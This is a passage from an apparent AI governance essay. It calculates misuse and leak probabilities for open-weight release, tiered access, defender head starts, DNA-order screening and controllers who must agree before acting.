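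White House officials told companies in August that they would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe a voluntary review with the same exemption, which leaves out the models that can most increase N, the number of capable actors.

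### Tiered access

Developers and governments can also choose an option between publishing a model's weights and limiting the model to a few companies. The tiers of access that Özcan and colleagues propose would let many people use a capable model but give few of them a copy.

The at-least-one formula applies to sharing weights with vetted users, because any one of them could leak the weights to the public. If each has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is 4.9% with 50 users and 86% with 2,000. Authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a small group, as *The Closing Window* notes, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that no other copies existed.

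Developers can also give selected defenders a head start and publish the weights later. Commey calculates the chance that these defenders deploy protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and publication follows after τ years, the chance is

[μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 - e^(-(μ + λ)τ)].

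With Commey's baseline λ of 0.95 and defenders who need six months on average (μ = 2), a six-month head start succeeds 52% of the time. Doubling the head start to a year raises this to 64%, and even an unlimited one would succeed only 68% of the time, because an adversary may find a substitute first. If defenders instead needed three months on average, a six-month head start would succeed 74% of the time. Helping defenders work faster can therefore raise the chance of success more than lengthening their head start.

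### Screening at physical bottlenecks

Another option is to leave access to AI alone and make a later step of an attack harder. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a p of 0.001, and that stricter screening of DNA orders would stop nine out of ten attacks. The risk would fall from 63% to 9.5%, about the same as if 900 people had lost the capability. Everyone could still use the AI model for other purposes, and the screeners would gain much less power than they would from controlling advanced AI.

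This works only where an attack has a step that is hard to avoid and easy to check. A cyberattack may have no such step, since a hacker with a capable model may need only a computer. Advanced chips are a stronger bottleneck for training large models than for running them, so chip controls limit the number of developers more than the number of users.

### Controllers who check one another

Several controllers are safest if none of them can act alone. Suppose five controllers each have an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse a capability. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of abuse is 41%. If three must agree, it falls to 0.9%.

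This result again assumes that the controllers decide independently. If there is also a 2% chance that one government or a shared interest sways all five, the total probability rises to 2.8%. The rule also fails if any controller has a copy that it can use without the others, and it slows legitimate uses because three controllers have to approve them.

Forethought suggests looser arrangements. A central project could train and test models but would have to share nearly equivalent ones with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Alternatively, several projects could remain independent but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. A central project could still ignore its limits once it became powerful enough, and Forethought has not seen a plan that seems robust enough to prevent this.
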